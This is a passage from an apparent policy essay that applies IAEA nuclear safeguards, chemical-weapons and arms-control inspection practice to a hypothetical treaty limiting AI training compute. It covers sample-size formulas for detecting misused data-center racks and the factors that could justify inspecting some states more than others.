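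The Criteria make the pessimistic assumption that any state might be able to process diverted material into a weapon because, the IAEA explains, the agency could not rule this out. The conversion times also assume that the state has already built and tested everything it needs. The agency therefore applied the same checks to eight kilograms of plutonium whether or not the state was known to have a plant that could process it, and spent most of its effort on states with big civilian nuclear industries.

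An AI treaty could copy much of this structure. A prohibited amount of training, say 10²⁷ operations, could replace the significant quantity, and the time a site needs to reach it could replace the conversion time. The pessimistic assumption would be that every state has the code, data and engineers for a forbidden run and lacks only the chips. That is a strong assumption about a country that has never trained a large model, but published methods and openly released models make it more plausible each year.

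A run of 10²⁷ operations would take 39 days at Aldora's big site and 176 days at each of Brevia's six sites. To arrive before such a run finished, inspectors would have to visit Aldora's big site about nine times a year and its smaller sites about three times in all. They would have to visit each of Brevia's sites about twice a year. Each state would therefore need roughly 12 visits a year, and a state with twice as many chips would need about 25. The number of visits rises in proportion to total capacity because a site with twice the chips finishes a run in half the time.

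The approach stops working at 10²⁴ operations, because any of Brevia's sites could finish that many within five hours. Inspectors would then need either to monitor continuously or to accept finding out afterwards from records that the operator could not alter.

### Chemical plants and missile bases

The Chemical Weapons Convention covers far more sites than the IAEA does, most of them ordinary factories. The inspectorate's staff must use a weighted random method, such as a computer program, to choose sites among plants that make certain widely traded chemicals with possible weapons uses, and among other large producers of organic chemicals. For these other producers, the weights reflect an equitable geographical spread, what the staff know about the site and its activities, and proposals from member states. None of these producers' sites can receive more than two such inspections a year.

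The treaty also caps the number of such inspections that a state can receive in a calendar year. In the text that the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, the cap is three plus 5% of the state's declared plant sites, or 20, whichever is lower. A state with 20 sites can receive up to four inspections, or one for every five sites. The cap reaches 20 at 340 sites, and additional sites don't raise it. A state with 1,000 sites therefore receives at most one inspection for every 50 sites.

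Random selection is attractive for an AI inspectorate because a government can know how many inspections to expect without knowing where they will take place. The cap would work less well for AI. Aldora and Brevia have six data centers each, so each could receive only three inspections a year, the same as a state with six sites of 100 chips. Factories of very different sizes can make dangerous amounts of a chemical, but what a data center can train depends heavily on its size.

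New START, the treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026, did not tie inspections to capacity. Each side could inspect the other up to 18 times a year, however many bases either had. Ten of these inspections were for bases with deployed missiles, submarines or bombers, and eight were for places that held only non-deployed weapons or related equipment.

Equal quotas made sense there because the treaty set the same limits for both sides, including 1,550 deployed warheads, and each side carried out its own inspections. A treaty between only the United States and China might use them too, because each government would find it hard to accept more visits than the other. In a treaty with dozens of members, equal quotas would mean that a state with one small data center received as many inspectors as a state with a hundred large ones. This is harder to defend, although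 it would be roughly right for one kind of violation.

### How many racks to check

Inspectors rarely have time to examine everything, so they take a random sample. A 1982 IAEA manual on safeguards statistics sets out how to choose the sample size. The planner assumes that someone has deliberately falsified the records, changing as few items as possible. If the amount to be caught is 8 kilograms of plutonium and each container holds 2 kilograms, that person would empty four containers. Finding one falsified container counts as detection, so the sample has to be large enough to include at least one of the four with the chosen probability.

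Let *N* be the number of items, *d* the number of falsified ones and *n* the number that inspectors check. Any particular falsified item escapes the sample with probability 1 − *n*/*N*. The chance that all *d* escape is then approximately

(1 − *n*/*N*)^*d*.

If the inspectorate accepts a chance β of missing them all, it sets this expression equal to β and solves for the sample size:

***n* ≈ *N*(1 − β^(1/*d*)).**

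For a detection probability of 90%, β is 0.1. With 10 falsified items among 1,000, 0.1^(1/10) is about 0.794, so inspectors need to check (1 − 0.794) × 1,000, or 206 items.

The formula is approximate because the falsified items' chances of escaping the sample aren't independent. Once one has escaped, slightly fewer places outside the sample remain for the others. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute Testing*, compare the IAEA's approximate calculation with the exact one. In this example the exact answer is 205, so inspectors using the approximation check one extra item.

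To apply this to AI, suppose that every rack in a data center holds 40 H100-equivalents. Aldora and Brevia then have 10,000 racks each. A falsified item is a rack that the operator reports as idle or serving customers but has used in a secret training run. Ten such racks hold 400 H100-equivalents. Under the MIRI draft's assumptions about speed, they could perform about 3 × 10²⁴ operations in just under three months, which is roughly the number used to train DeepSeek-V3. If inspectors come every quarter and have to catch a run of that size, *d* is 10.

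The number of racks to check depends on whether the dangerous amount stays at ten racks or grows with the state's stock.

| Racks in the state | Sample to catch 10 misused racks | Sample to catch misuse of 1% of racks |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 206 | 206 |
| 10,000 | 2,057 | 228 |
| 100,000 | 20,567 | 230 |

*For a detection probability of 90%.*

In the middle column, a state with ten times the racks needs ten times the checks, because the violation inspectors are looking for stays the same size as the number of racks grows. In the right-hand column, the violation grows in proportion to the racks, so the sample levels off near 230 however large the state is. For the same reason, an opinion poll of about a thousand people works nearly as well for a large country as for a small one.

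Inspection should therefore grow in proportion to capacity only if the dangerous amount is fixed, whatever the size of the stock. Growth with the square root of capacity is an intermediate case. For 90% detection, *n* is roughly 2.3 × *N*/*d* unless *d* is very small, so if the dangerous amount grew with the square root of the stock, the sample would too. Paragraph 80 of INFCIRC/153 uses a square root without giving this reason, but a negotiator who proposed one for AI should be ready to give it.

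The MIRI draft, like any ban on training runs above a fixed number of operations, sets an absolute limit. A forbidden model would be equally dangerous however many chips its country had, so inspection effort under such a treaty should rise roughly in proportion to a state's chips. A treaty meant to preserve a balance between rivals might set a relative limit instead. If it let each state use a fifth of its chips for training, and inspectors needed to detect a breach of one percentage point, about 230 checks would be enough for every state, and New START's equal quotas would be close to correct.

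Even with an absolute limit, the dangerous number of racks would fall from ten as algorithms improved. If they improve threefold a year, as the MIRI draft assumes, a cheating government would need four racks next year and two the year after to train an equally capable model in the same time. The sample for Brevia would rise from 2,057 racks to about 4,380 and then 6,840, even if Brevia bought no more chips. The inspectorate could hardly hire fast enough, so it would have to automate most of the checks or accept a lower detection probability.

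Lowering the target chance of detection saves inspectors a lot of work. If ten of 10,000 racks are misused, inspectors need to check 2,057 for a 90% chance of finding at least one, 670 for a 50% chance and 221 for a 20% chance. The IAEA has set different targets for different materials, and an AI inspectorate might do the same for different kinds of data center, or set lower targets for states with good records.

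### What the sampling rule leaves out

Racks differ in computing capacity. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* examines the same problem for nuclear material, where the standard plan treats every item in a group as holding an equal amount. Suppose that 500 of Brevia's racks hold 80 H100-equivalents each and the other 9,000 hold 40 each. A cheat would use the higher-capacity racks and need only five. To catch a cheat using five of the 9,500 racks, inspectors would have to check about 3,510.

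They can do better by sampling the two kinds separately, checking 185 dense racks and about 1,850 ordinary ones. Brevia would gain nothing by splitting the secret run between the two kinds. If half of it ran in each group, the chance of escaping notice would be about 0.1^½ in each, so the chance of escaping notice in both would still be about 0.1.

A check can also miss a misused rack. Instruments can show that a falsified container of plutonium is empty or short, but a rack looks the same whatever it computed last month, so an inspector has to rely on logs, power data and perhaps a rerun of stored work. If those methods expose a misused rack only half the time, inspectors need to check twice as many racks, about 4,110 of Brevia's 10,000. If the methods work less than about a fifth of the time, even checking every rack would leave the detection probability below 90%.

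Computing work is also easy to move, so an operator who learned which racks inspectors had chosen could shift a secret run to other racks within minutes. Inspectors would therefore have to sample past records that the operator had already handed over and could not change. The IAEA has a similar arrangement, called a "mailbox". Operators submit time-stamped declarations of what a facility is doing, cannot take them back, and do not know which ones inspectors will later verify. An AI version might require a sealed log for every rack every day.

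Measuring only the total, for example by reading a whole site's power meter, would be cheaper, but small errors in a large total can hide a dangerous amount. The 1982 IAEA manual gives the example of a fuel plant that takes in 1,536 kilograms of plutonium. Measurement errors alone give the plant's material balance a standard deviation of 3.3 kilograms, about 0.2% of the input. A loss of 8 kilograms might just be detectable. At a plant ten times the size with the same percentage error, the same loss would be indistinguishable from measurement error. Ten of Brevia's racks are 0.1% of its stock, so a power reading accurate to 1% would not reveal them.

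The formula also covers only declared racks. Searching for hidden sites needs its own share of the staff, and the sampling rule can't set that share because nobody knows *N* for those sites.

Suppose one inspector can check the records of 80 racks in a day. A sample of 2,057 racks then takes about 26 person-days, and four quarterly inspections take 103. That is close to the 100 person-days assumed earlier for Aldora and Brevia, or one person-day per year for every 4,000 H100-equivalents. At that rate, a state with 40,000 H100-equivalents would receive about ten person-days a year. The figure of 80 racks a day is invented, and a treaty would need trials at real data centers to replace it. The treaty would probably also need a fixed allowance for each site, like the 100 person-days in the IAEA's formula for fuel plants, because inspectors have to travel and learn the layout even if the site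 has few racks.

### The case for letting the formula decide

A pure capacity rule would stop there, giving Aldora and Brevia about 100 person-days of inspection each. Its supporters can make three main claims for it.

A formula makes inspection predictable. Before ratifying, a government could work out from its chip count how many inspector visits it would have to host next year and how many more a new data center would add. Companies could plan around the visits, and the inspectorate could forecast its budget from chip sales.

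But a government that means to cheat can do the same arithmetic, and formulas with sharp thresholds encourage evasion. Under INFCIRC/153, a facility just below five effective kilograms receives at most one routine inspection a year. Under a cap like the Chemical Weapons Convention's, a state could reduce its inspections by merging sites. Most of this problem disappears if the formula is smooth, uses the state's total, and sets only the amount of inspection. INFCIRC/153 lets the agency carry out some routine inspections without notice, on the principle of random sampling. Brevia could know that inspectors would check 2,057 racks this quarter and still have a poor chance of guessing which ones.

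Supporters also argue that a formula is hard to politicize. No official has to judge one government more trustworthy than another, so governments cannot lobby for a favorable judgment, and a state that receives more inspectors has no reason to take offense. If Brevia complains, the inspectorate can show it the calculation.

The politics would then move to the negotiation of the formula. States would know roughly how many chips they have going in, and each would push for the measure, exponent and thresholds that suit it. A state with a huge stock would favour a square root, for example. The bargaining might also continue after the formula is agreed. INFCIRC/153 lets the IAEA and a state agree to change the maximum figures if the agency's board finds the change reasonable. Still, a dispute over a constant that applies to everyone is easier to see and settle than a yearly dispute over each government's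 character, so this claim seems to hold in a weaker form.

The third claim concerns intentions. Inspectors are poor judges of what a government secretly plans, and plans can change after an election or a coup, while a data center stays where it is for years. The IAEA's planners already avoid such guesses. When they analyze how a state might acquire material for a weapon, they consider what is technically plausible, not whether the state intends to do it. The statistical manual assumes deliberate falsification everywhere, so it singles out no state. A capacity rule would treat AI states the same way.

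Much of what the rule ignores can be assessed without knowing a state's intentions. When Brevia keeps inspectors at the gate for two days, the delay could spoil the evidence whatever the motive. Suppose the delay gives operators time to clean up half of the misused racks. Inspectors who check 2,057 racks in each state would then have a 90% chance of catching a ten-rack violation in Aldora but only a 68% chance in Brevia, where five misused racks would be left to find. To get back to 90%, they would have to check about 3,690 racks in Brevia, assuming they could still trust its records.

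A rule can give two states equal effort or equal detection probability, but usually not both. A formula based on chips alone gives equal effort. To equalize detection probability, the inspectorate would have to consider how each state treats inspectors, even if it ignored the state's reasons.

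## What happened when IAEA inspections followed nuclear material

No one has tried a capacity rule on AI chips, but the IAEA has long experience with a similar rule for nuclear material. Under the Safeguards Criteria, how much the agency inspected a state depended mostly on the state's facilities and nuclear material. Critics said this sent inspectors mainly to countries such as Japan, Germany and Canada, which few governments suspected of wanting a bomb. It left less time for states with small nuclear industries, some of which were secretly pursuing weapons.

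In a July 2011 speech, Herman Nackaerts, then head of the IAEA's safeguards department, said the system had been "manifestly failing in its primary objective" of detecting activities like those in Iraq, Libya, Syria and Iran. Nackaerts said the serious cases had arisen in states with limited nuclear facilities and had involved undeclared or previously exempted material. *How Well Will the IAEA Be Able To Safeguard More Nuclear Materials* (Roberts 2012) quotes the speech and adds that the agency's detection goals covered hundreds of very low-risk facilities, more than it had the resources for.

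These remarks concern types of state and facility, and they give no percentages. Commentators sometimes say that Japan, Germany and Canada accounted for more than half of all inspection effort, but usually without a source that readers could check. This is probably partly because the IAEA marks its state-by-state figures "for official use only". Roberts noted in 2012 that outsiders could not find out what the agency spent inspecting a particular country, though the figures for 2014 and 2019 have since become public.

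### Where the inspectors went

The table draws on the IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020) and *Safeguards Implementation Report for 2014* (2015). A "day in the field" is one calendar day of one inspector's time, including travel, rest and visits other than inspections, such as checks on a plant's design.

| State | Year | Facilities | Inspections | Days in the field | Days per facility | Estimated cost (€ million) |
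|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 2014 | 125 | 315 | 2,745 | 22 | 18.4 |
| | 2019 | 125 | 279 | 2,735 | 22 | 20.3 |
| Germany | 2014 | 70 | 185 | 672 | 10 | 6.7 |
| | 2019 | 67 | 168 | 604 | 9 | 6.3 |
| Canada | 2014 | 34 | 161 | 818 | 24 | 5.4 |
| | 2019 | 33 | 246 | 1,423 | 43 | 11.9 |
| South Korea | 2014 | 44 | 60 | 643 | 15 | 4.2 |
| | 2019 | 46 | 59 | 611 | 13 | 4.9 |
| Brazil | 2014 | 22 | 43 | 367 | 17 | 3.2 |
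| | 2019 | 23 | 59 | 375 | 16 | 3.8 |
| Iran | 2014 | 18 | 361 | 2,230 | 124 | 12.5 |
| | 2019 | 21 | 432 | 1,849 | 88 | 18.2 |

*Facilities exclude places that hold only small amounts of nuclear material, though the days include visits to them. Costs cover the regular budget only.*

Both years fall well after the reforms began, and by the end of 2019 the agency had written State-level approaches for 131 states, so the table can't show how lopsided its work was in the 1980s. The costs are also harder to compare across years than the days are, because the agency was still revising its cost model in 2014.

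Japan, Germany and Canada together received 33% of all field days in 2014 and 36% in 2019. This roughly matched their share of the world's safeguarded facilities, which was 33% in 2014 and 31% in 2019. Germany had 9% of the facilities in 2019 but received 5% of the days. Canada's share of the days was more than twice its share of the facilities, probably in part because its power reactors refuel while running, which gives inspectors more fuel movements to follow.

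In *Analysis of the IAEA's Approach to Allocation of Safeguards Resources*, Robertson (2016) tested the pattern across all states with figures for 2013 and 2014. The size of a state's safeguarded nuclear industry explained much of the variation in cost and person-days of inspection, and the relationship was nearly linear. Robertson found this surprising because the number of ways a state could get material for a bomb doesn't simply rise in proportion to the size of its industry. Robertson concluded that the agency was still treating states in a largely "uniform" manner years after it had adopted the State-level concept. However, the sampling formula also predicts a linear relationship when the amount inspectors need to detect is fixed, as a significant quantity is.

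Iran is the obvious exception in the table, with 3% of the facilities in 2019 but 14% of the days. Some of those days may have been extra work under the 2015 nuclear deal, which took 1,196 field days that year and cost €4.1 million on top of the regular budget. It is unclear whether Iran's 1,849 days include those 1,196. If they do, ordinary safeguards in Iran took 653 days, or 31 per facility, fewer than in Canada. The 2014 figures have a similar problem because the agency spent €6.4 million of extra contributions that year on monitoring an interim deal with Iran.

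Effort per significant quantity is harder to work out, because the agency reports nuclear material only for groups of states.

| Group of states, 2019 | Material (significant quantities) | Days in the field | Days per 1,000 significant quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broader conclusion and integrated safeguards (includes Japan, Germany, Canada, South Korea) | 162,890 | 8,511 | 52 |
| Additional Protocol but no broader conclusion (includes Iran) | 1,253 | 2,117 | 1,690 |
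| Comprehensive agreement only (includes Brazil) | 3,861 | 910 | 236 |
| Agreements on specific items (India, Israel, Pakistan) | 4,260 | 850 | 200 |
| Voluntary agreements (five nuclear-weapon states) | 35,182 | 711 | 20 |

*Calculated from the IAEA report. The first group includes Taiwan. The material excludes an estimated 9,000 significant quantities of plutonium in reactors that states had not yet reported separately.*

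Iran can't have reported more material than its whole group did, so it received at least 1.5 inspection days per significant quantity, about 28 times the first group's rate. Even if only 653 of those days were for ordinary safeguards, Iran's rate was still at least ten times the first group's.

The trusted states received fewer inspection days than their share of the material would suggest. The first group held 97% of all the material under comprehensive safeguards and received 74% of the field days that went to states with such agreements. But about four-fifths of its material was plutonium inside spent fuel or reactor cores. Much of the spent fuel stays in ponds and casks for years, and inspectors can use seals and cameras for a good part of the checking. According to Roberts, the amount of material under safeguards grew fivefold between 1987 and 2010 while the number of inspection days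 stayed roughly constant.

Whether Japan was over-inspected therefore depends on the measure. Japan received slightly more than its share of inspection by number of facilities, but its group received less than its share by amount of nuclear material. A critic who measured by how suspicious each state seemed would say that Japan received far too much.

### Iran and France in 2012

People had already misread such numbers. In June 2013 someone leaked the agency's report for 2012 to journalists, and figures from it spread on Twitter. *Safeguards in the Spotlight* (Hibbs 2013) collected some of the tweets as examples of how a little knowledge can mislead. One contrasted the 1,356 calendar days inspectors spent in Iran with the 180 they spent in France, "Europe's biggest nuclear power". Another noted that Iran alone had received 11% of the inspections, and called this bias.

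France is a poor comparison with Iran because it is a nuclear-weapon state whose voluntary agreement covers only selected facilities. In 2014 the IAEA selected three of 17 facilities and spent 192 days on them. That was about 64 days per selected facility, more than six times the German rate, but the total left out most of France's nuclear industry. Euratom, the European Union's nuclear safeguards body, covers all civilian nuclear material in France, and its inspectors visit the facilities the IAEA does not select, according to a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center. Germany would have been a fairer comparison. In 2014 Iran received more than three times as many field days as Germany, with about a quarter as many facilities.

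The tweets also accused the agency of overlooking other states' failings, since 71 states had been slow to answer its requests in 2012. Hibbs pointed out that nearly all the states that were often late were developing countries with very few declared nuclear activities, and none had an advanced nuclear industry. Many didn't understand their duties or lacked the staff to meet them. If the agency had moved inspectors from Japan to the states that were often late, many of them would have had almost nothing to inspect.

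An AI inspectorate that published only totals could face similar trouble. If it reported 130 person-days of inspection in Brevia and 80 in Aldora, Brevia's government could call the difference prejudice, and few outsiders could tell whether it was right. The inspectorate would also have to publish each state's chip count, the number of sites covered and the reason for any adjustment.

### Whether the effort was wasted

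The argument that the IAEA wasted effort counting fuel in trusted states, where nobody expected inspectors to find anything, rests mainly on what the agency missed elsewhere. Roberts reviews four secret nuclear programs, in Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Libya. The agency appears to have formally met its goals for timely detection in all four, yet its inspectors uncovered only the North Korean violations. An opposition group supplied the first evidence about Iran, and Libya's government announced its own program.

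However, the same inspectors might not have done better elsewhere. Halving the agency's field days in Japan, Germany and Canada in 2019 would have freed about 2,380 days, more than it spent in all 62 states that had an Additional Protocol but not the broader conclusion, Iran included. But 50 of those states had no nuclear facilities, and the 11 others besides Iran had only 22 in total, so the freed inspectors would soon have run out of declared sites to visit.

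The secret programs were mostly not at declared sites. The agency needed wider access, satellite images, trade data and tips from governments to find them, and a hundred more visits to a declared reactor in Libya would have provided none of these. The agency spent an estimated €20.3 million on Japan in 2019, about a seventh of its regular safeguards budget, and cutting inspections there could have helped pay for this work. There is a reasonable case that some of the money should have been spent elsewhere, but more on finding undeclared sites than on the same inspections in less trusted countries.

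### What impartial checking requires

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD 2017), a Washington think tank, describes the IAEA's criteria as meant to be "uniform and nondiscriminatory". Even under such a standard, most inspectors go to the countries with the most sensitive plants.

In 2019 the trusted countries, meaning those with the broader conclusion and integrated safeguards, held practically all the unirradiated plutonium under comprehensive safeguards. It came to 1,131 significant quantities, or about nine tonnes. Among these countries, inspection effort varied greatly by type of facility.

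| Type of facility | Facilities | Person-days of inspection | Person-days per facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment plants | 5 | 344 | 69 |
| Reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from spent fuel | 10 | 455 | 46 |
| Fuel fabrication plants | 27 | 804 | 30 |
| Conversion plants, which change uranium's chemical form | 8 | 218 | 27 |
| Separate stores | 121 | 658 | 5 |
| Power reactors | 220 | 1,069 | 5 |
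| Research reactors | 105 | 289 | 3 |

*Calculated from the IAEA report for 2019.*

The first four types made up 9% of the group's facilities and took 44% of the person-days. It is hard to call this waste, because an enrichment plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material, whoever owns it. *Strengthening Nuclear Safeguards*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, lists Japan and Brazil among the "nuclear-weapon-capable" states that should accept rigorous monitoring.

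Which state owned a plant still made some difference. In the group that includes Iran, three enrichment plants took 622 person-days of inspection, or 207 each. Nearly all of that must have been in Iran, because the other 61 states together received only 97 person-days across all facility types. Part of this may again have been work under the nuclear deal, and the plants may differ in size. But even a system that Robertson had described as largely uniform could put three times as much effort into a plant when its owner was under suspicion.

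South Korea's case shows the risk of relying on a state's good reputation. Few people would have suspected it, but in 2004, after ratifying its Additional Protocol, it revealed that scientists had used undeclared nuclear material in enrichment experiments as recently as 2000 and in other experiments as far back as 1979. The government said that the scientists had not told senior officials. The agency's board expressed serious concern but, as Roberts recounts, did not refer the case to the UN Security Council. Routine inspections had not exposed the experiments, so the case doesn't show that heavy inspection works.

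A stronger claim is that inspection helped to create the trust. The Belfer Center paper argues that, without effective verification, states would have remained suspicious of one another's nuclear programs, and many would have kept a weapons option "just in case". If that is right, critics who cite Japan's good reputation as a reason to inspect it less are overlooking that inspection helped to produce that reputation.

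This is plausible but difficult to test. Japan and Germany were also allies of the United States and protected by its nuclear weapons, which gave them less reason to build their own and gave their neighbors another reason not to worry. The best evidence in the paper comes from Argentina and Brazil, which began inspecting each other's nuclear sites in 1990, some years before either joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The inspections played an important part in building confidence between them, but relations had presumably already improved before the two governments agreed to open their plants to each other.

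For enrichment, reprocessing and fuel plants, the case for impartial checking seems stronger than the complaint about waste. The complaint is more convincing for the reactors, stores and small sites that took up the other 56% of the person-days, and most of Roberts's very low-risk facilities are probably among them. Negotiators could keep one strict standard for the most dangerous sites and ease it elsewhere.

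### What carries over to AI

The biggest difference is in who gets inspected. In 2019 the five nuclear-weapon states had 400 facilities eligible for IAEA inspection, and the agency selected 11. The United States had 273 of these, and the agency selected one, where it spent 23.5 field days. The five states together accounted for 5% of the agency's field days.

An AI treaty would instead apply mainly to the states with the most AI computing power. These states would also receive the most inspection under a capacity rule, and other governments have the most reason to worry about their AI programs. The standard complaint against the IAEA, that it spent its time inspecting harmless states, would therefore be much weaker against an AI treaty. A state like Aldora, which has many chips and nothing to hide, could still make that complaint.

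An AI inspectorate would instead face a new problem, because it would probably depend on money from the states it inspected most. A government unhappy with its inspection schedule could threaten to stop paying. In 2019 the United States provided €18.95 million of the €28 million that the IAEA received in extra contributions for safeguards, or 68%. But the agency was hardly inspecting the United States, so this money put little pressure on how it treated the country. Fixed, compulsory contributions would reduce the danger for an AI inspectorate but not remove it.

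The IAEA's savings on large stocks would also be hard to repeat with chips. Spent fuel can sit under seal for years, and inspectors can see from a broken seal that someone may have touched it. An operator cannot use chips while they are sealed, and can switch unsealed chips to a prohibited job within minutes. An AI inspectorate should therefore not expect its workload to stay level while the world's stock of chips grows fivefold.

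Whether Nackaerts's warning about states with small programs applies depends on where the treaty sets its limit. A state with 10,000 H100-equivalents could reach 10²⁴ operations in little over a day but would need more than three years to reach 10²⁷. If the limit were 10²⁷, inspectors could concentrate on the states with the most computing capacity and miss little, as long as nobody had hidden a large data center. If it were 10²⁴, dozens of minor states could break the treaty between two visits, and a rule that sent nearly all inspectors to the largest stocks would repeat the mistake that the IAEA's critics complained about.

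## Deciding which facts about a state may count

A capacity rule gives Aldora and Brevia about 100 person-days of inspection each. To treat them differently, the inspectorate must be able to say which facts about Brevia justify the difference and what each fact changes. The IAEA had to answer the same questions when it moved away from the Safeguards Criteria. Under the State-level concept, its planners may use six kinds of fact about a state, and each kind affects only certain planning steps.

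### From possible routes to an annual plan

For every state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, planners start from the same three aims. Inspectors should be able to detect diversion of declared nuclear material, secret production or processing at declared facilities, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state.

The planners then do an acquisition path analysis, mapping the technically plausible routes by which the state could get material for a bomb, whatever its government intends. According to Bytchkov and Cooley's *IAEA Safeguards System*, a route is plausible if it would give the state one significant quantity, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, within five years.

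The IAEA's *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013) gives the example of a state whose only nuclear facility is a reactor. The state could remove spent fuel and extract the plutonium at a secret reprocessing plant. Inspectors try to detect each step, and the agency calls each of these aims a technical objective. They can check the fuel against the accounts to detect its removal. To detect secret reprocessing, they can take environmental samples at research institutes, use the Additional Protocol to visit places other than the reactor, and study information about the country's research.

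A state with a larger nuclear industry has more ways to obtain material for a weapon. A state with a uranium conversion plant and a research reactor could divert uranium from the plant, make it into targets at a secret workshop, irradiate the targets in the declared reactor, and separate the plutonium at another secret site. Inspectors would have to watch for four steps, only two of which happen at places they already know.

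Because inspectors can't watch every step equally, planners rank the objectives. They consider how quickly the state could complete a route, what material it has, what its engineers can do, how well inspectors could detect the step, and how many routes one objective would cover. They set a performance target for each objective, such as a required chance of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a set period. They then choose the measures, if possible identifying more than one option per objective so that they can compare costs. They schedule the year's work in an annual implementation plan, which they can revise when something new turns up.

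The Safeguards Criteria listed the checks but not the objectives behind them. The IAEA concluded that, as a result, safeguards work had focused more on completing the list than on meeting those objectives.

The newer method involves a lot of judgment. Bytchkov and Cooley note that the result depends on the state evaluation group, the team of IAEA staff assigned to each state. The group must judge the state's technical abilities and how long it would need to develop a missing one. Kim, Renda and Cojazzi (2016) found that such time estimates can be very uncertain and open to bias. The agency has responded by standardizing the work. It told its 67th General Conference that it had introduced department-wide values for the performance targets. Vincze, Mesojedec and colleagues (2026), in *PATHFINDER*, describe software that gives each group the minimum frequency and intensity of checks needed to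 meet its targets. This should make the groups more consistent, but the software can't correct a poor estimate of what a state can do.

*Systems Approach to Arms Control Verification*, by Allen, Dreicer and colleagues, describes a November 2014 exercise that tested the method outside nuclear safeguards, for arms control. An AI inspectorate could try something similar. Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁷ operations, and a state has one declared data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents. The government could secretly do a banned run at the declared site, which would take about 3.2 years. It could smuggle in 100,000 more chips and finish the run at a hidden site in about four months. It could also rent computing power abroad through a front company. The inspectorate's technical objectives would be to detect misreported work at the declared site, chips missing from the register, unexplained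 buildings with large power supplies, and disguised rentals.

The IAEA's five-year horizon would probably be too long for AI, because a state can buy and install chips much faster. With a one-year horizon, planners could leave secret training runs at declared sites out of the analysis for any state with fewer than about 32,000 H100-equivalents. Inspectors could then spend most of their time in those states on smuggling and rentals. If the limit were 10²⁴ operations, planners would have to keep such runs in the analysis.

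### The six factors

The IAEA calls its list of six State-specific factors exhaustive, so planners may not add a seventh for a state they find worrying.

| State-specific factor | Example | What it may influence |
|---|---|---|
| Type of safeguards agreement, and the conclusion the IAEA has drawn | The state has an Additional Protocol but not the broader conclusion | Objectives, choice of measures, and the planning, conduct and evaluation of the work |
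| Nuclear fuel cycle and related technical capabilities | The state has a power reactor but little other nuclear industry | Path analysis, and the setting and ranking of technical objectives |
| Technical capabilities of the national or regional system of nuclear accounting | The national authority carries out its own inspections | Chances to save effort in conducting the work and evaluating results |
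| The IAEA's ability to use certain measures | The state permits remote data transmission | Choice of measures, and their frequency and intensity in the annual plan |
| Nature and scope of cooperation | Reports arrive complete and on time | Focus, frequency and intensity in the annual plan, and conduct of the work |
| The IAEA's experience in the state | Cloudy water in storage ponds makes spent fuel hard to check | Choice of measures, frequency and intensity in the annual plan, and the conduct and evaluation of the work |

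*Influences from the IAEA's 2014 document. Examples from that document and the IAEA glossary.*

Only the first two factors affect the objectives. Cooley and Moran, in *Assessment and Use of State-Specific Factors in the Implementation of Safeguards*, give the example of a state that could build gas centrifuges. Planners might give higher priority there to detecting the production or import of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich.

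Cooperation covers the agency's conduct as well as the state's. The IAEA is supposed to give timely notice of visits, report their results promptly and answer a state's questions. An AI treaty should give its inspectorate the same duties. Otherwise Brevia could be marked down for a late answer when the inspectorate had sent the question late.

### Equal objectives, unequal work

According to Cooley and Moran, a state's poor cooperation doesn't change its possible routes to a weapon or the inspectors' objectives and priorities. But inspectors may have to work harder to meet those objectives, by reviewing more records, taking more measurements or staying longer. Good cooperation can reduce that work. This distinction would matter a lot to Brevia.

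Because of the delays at Brevia's gate, inspectors might have to check about 3,690 racks there each quarter to reach the same detection probability as checking 2,057 in Aldora. If each inspector checks 80 racks a day, that is about 185 person-days a year in Brevia and 103 in Aldora. Officials could hold both states to the same detection probability and show why meeting it takes more inspection time in Brevia, without calling Brevia untrustworthy.

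In practice the distinction is less clear, because planners learn much of what they know about a state's capabilities from its own reports. Bad reporting therefore makes their list of possible routes less reliable. If Brevia's late declaration leaves out a new hall, the planners will miss any route that runs through it.

A state's cooperation can also affect the objectives indirectly, through the broader conclusion that the IAEA draws each year. Some states with an Additional Protocol lack this conclusion because the IAEA found deficiencies in important areas of their cooperation. Cooley and Moran explain that the conclusion can lower the priority of some objectives. For spent fuel at a power reactor, the IAEA might then accept a lower detection probability or later detection. In states with the conclusion, the agency also doesn't have to pursue every technical objective every year.

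An AI treaty should say whether it allows extra work to keep the detection probability equal or a lower detection probability for states in good standing. The extra work is fairly easy to defend, but the lower probability is a concession, and negotiators would have to decide how large it could be.

### Why the factors don't add up to a score

Cooley and Moran concluded that the factors as a whole could not be meaningfully quantified, but that some parts could be graded. For inspector access alone, they list thirteen things to assess, including whether inspectors can travel to a site without delay, whether they can take their notes away, and whether a crane operator is there when they need one. Assessors could give each practice one of four grades, ranging from worth recommending to other states down to making safeguards less effective.

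Combining the grades creates problems. A missing crane operator and a locked door are not equally serious, so the grades need weights, which would have to differ between states because what matters most depends on each state's nuclear industry. Culture and politics would influence whoever chose the weights, and any ranking of states could cause an immediate dispute. Even if everyone accepted the ranking, inspectors couldn't use it to decide what to do differently, and it wouldn't help the state improve.

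The late accounting reports of 2012 show how much depends on the method of counting. *Serious Deficiencies Exposed by Latest IAEA Safeguards Implementation Report* (Goldschmidt, 2013) cites figures from the IAEA's leaked report for that year on accounting reports that arrived more than forty days late.

| State | Reports over forty days late | Share of the reports it owed |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | More than 180 | 18% |
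| Egypt | 20 | 4% |
| Thailand | 16 | 81% |
| Syria | 2 | 100% |

Brazil ranks worst by number and Syria best, but by share Syria ranks worst and Egypt best. Neither ranking shows which state was most likely to be hiding something. Syria's two reports look trivial, but the IAEA's board had found the country in noncompliance the year before, for other reasons. By 2012 Syria was also in a civil war, which could delay any state's reports.

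An inspectorate still has to give each state a single number of person-days, and outsiders will rank states by it. That number is easier to explain if it adds up the days needed for each task. Brevia's 185 person-days would be 103 for the ordinary sample plus 82 for the effect of delays at the gate, and Brevia could remove the 82 by letting inspectors in promptly. A published table of adjustments, like the one that gave a multiplier of 1.3 for delaying inspectors, could withstand Cooley and Moran's objection if each entry reflected the extra work that one particular fact causes.

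### Record, transparency, competence and trust

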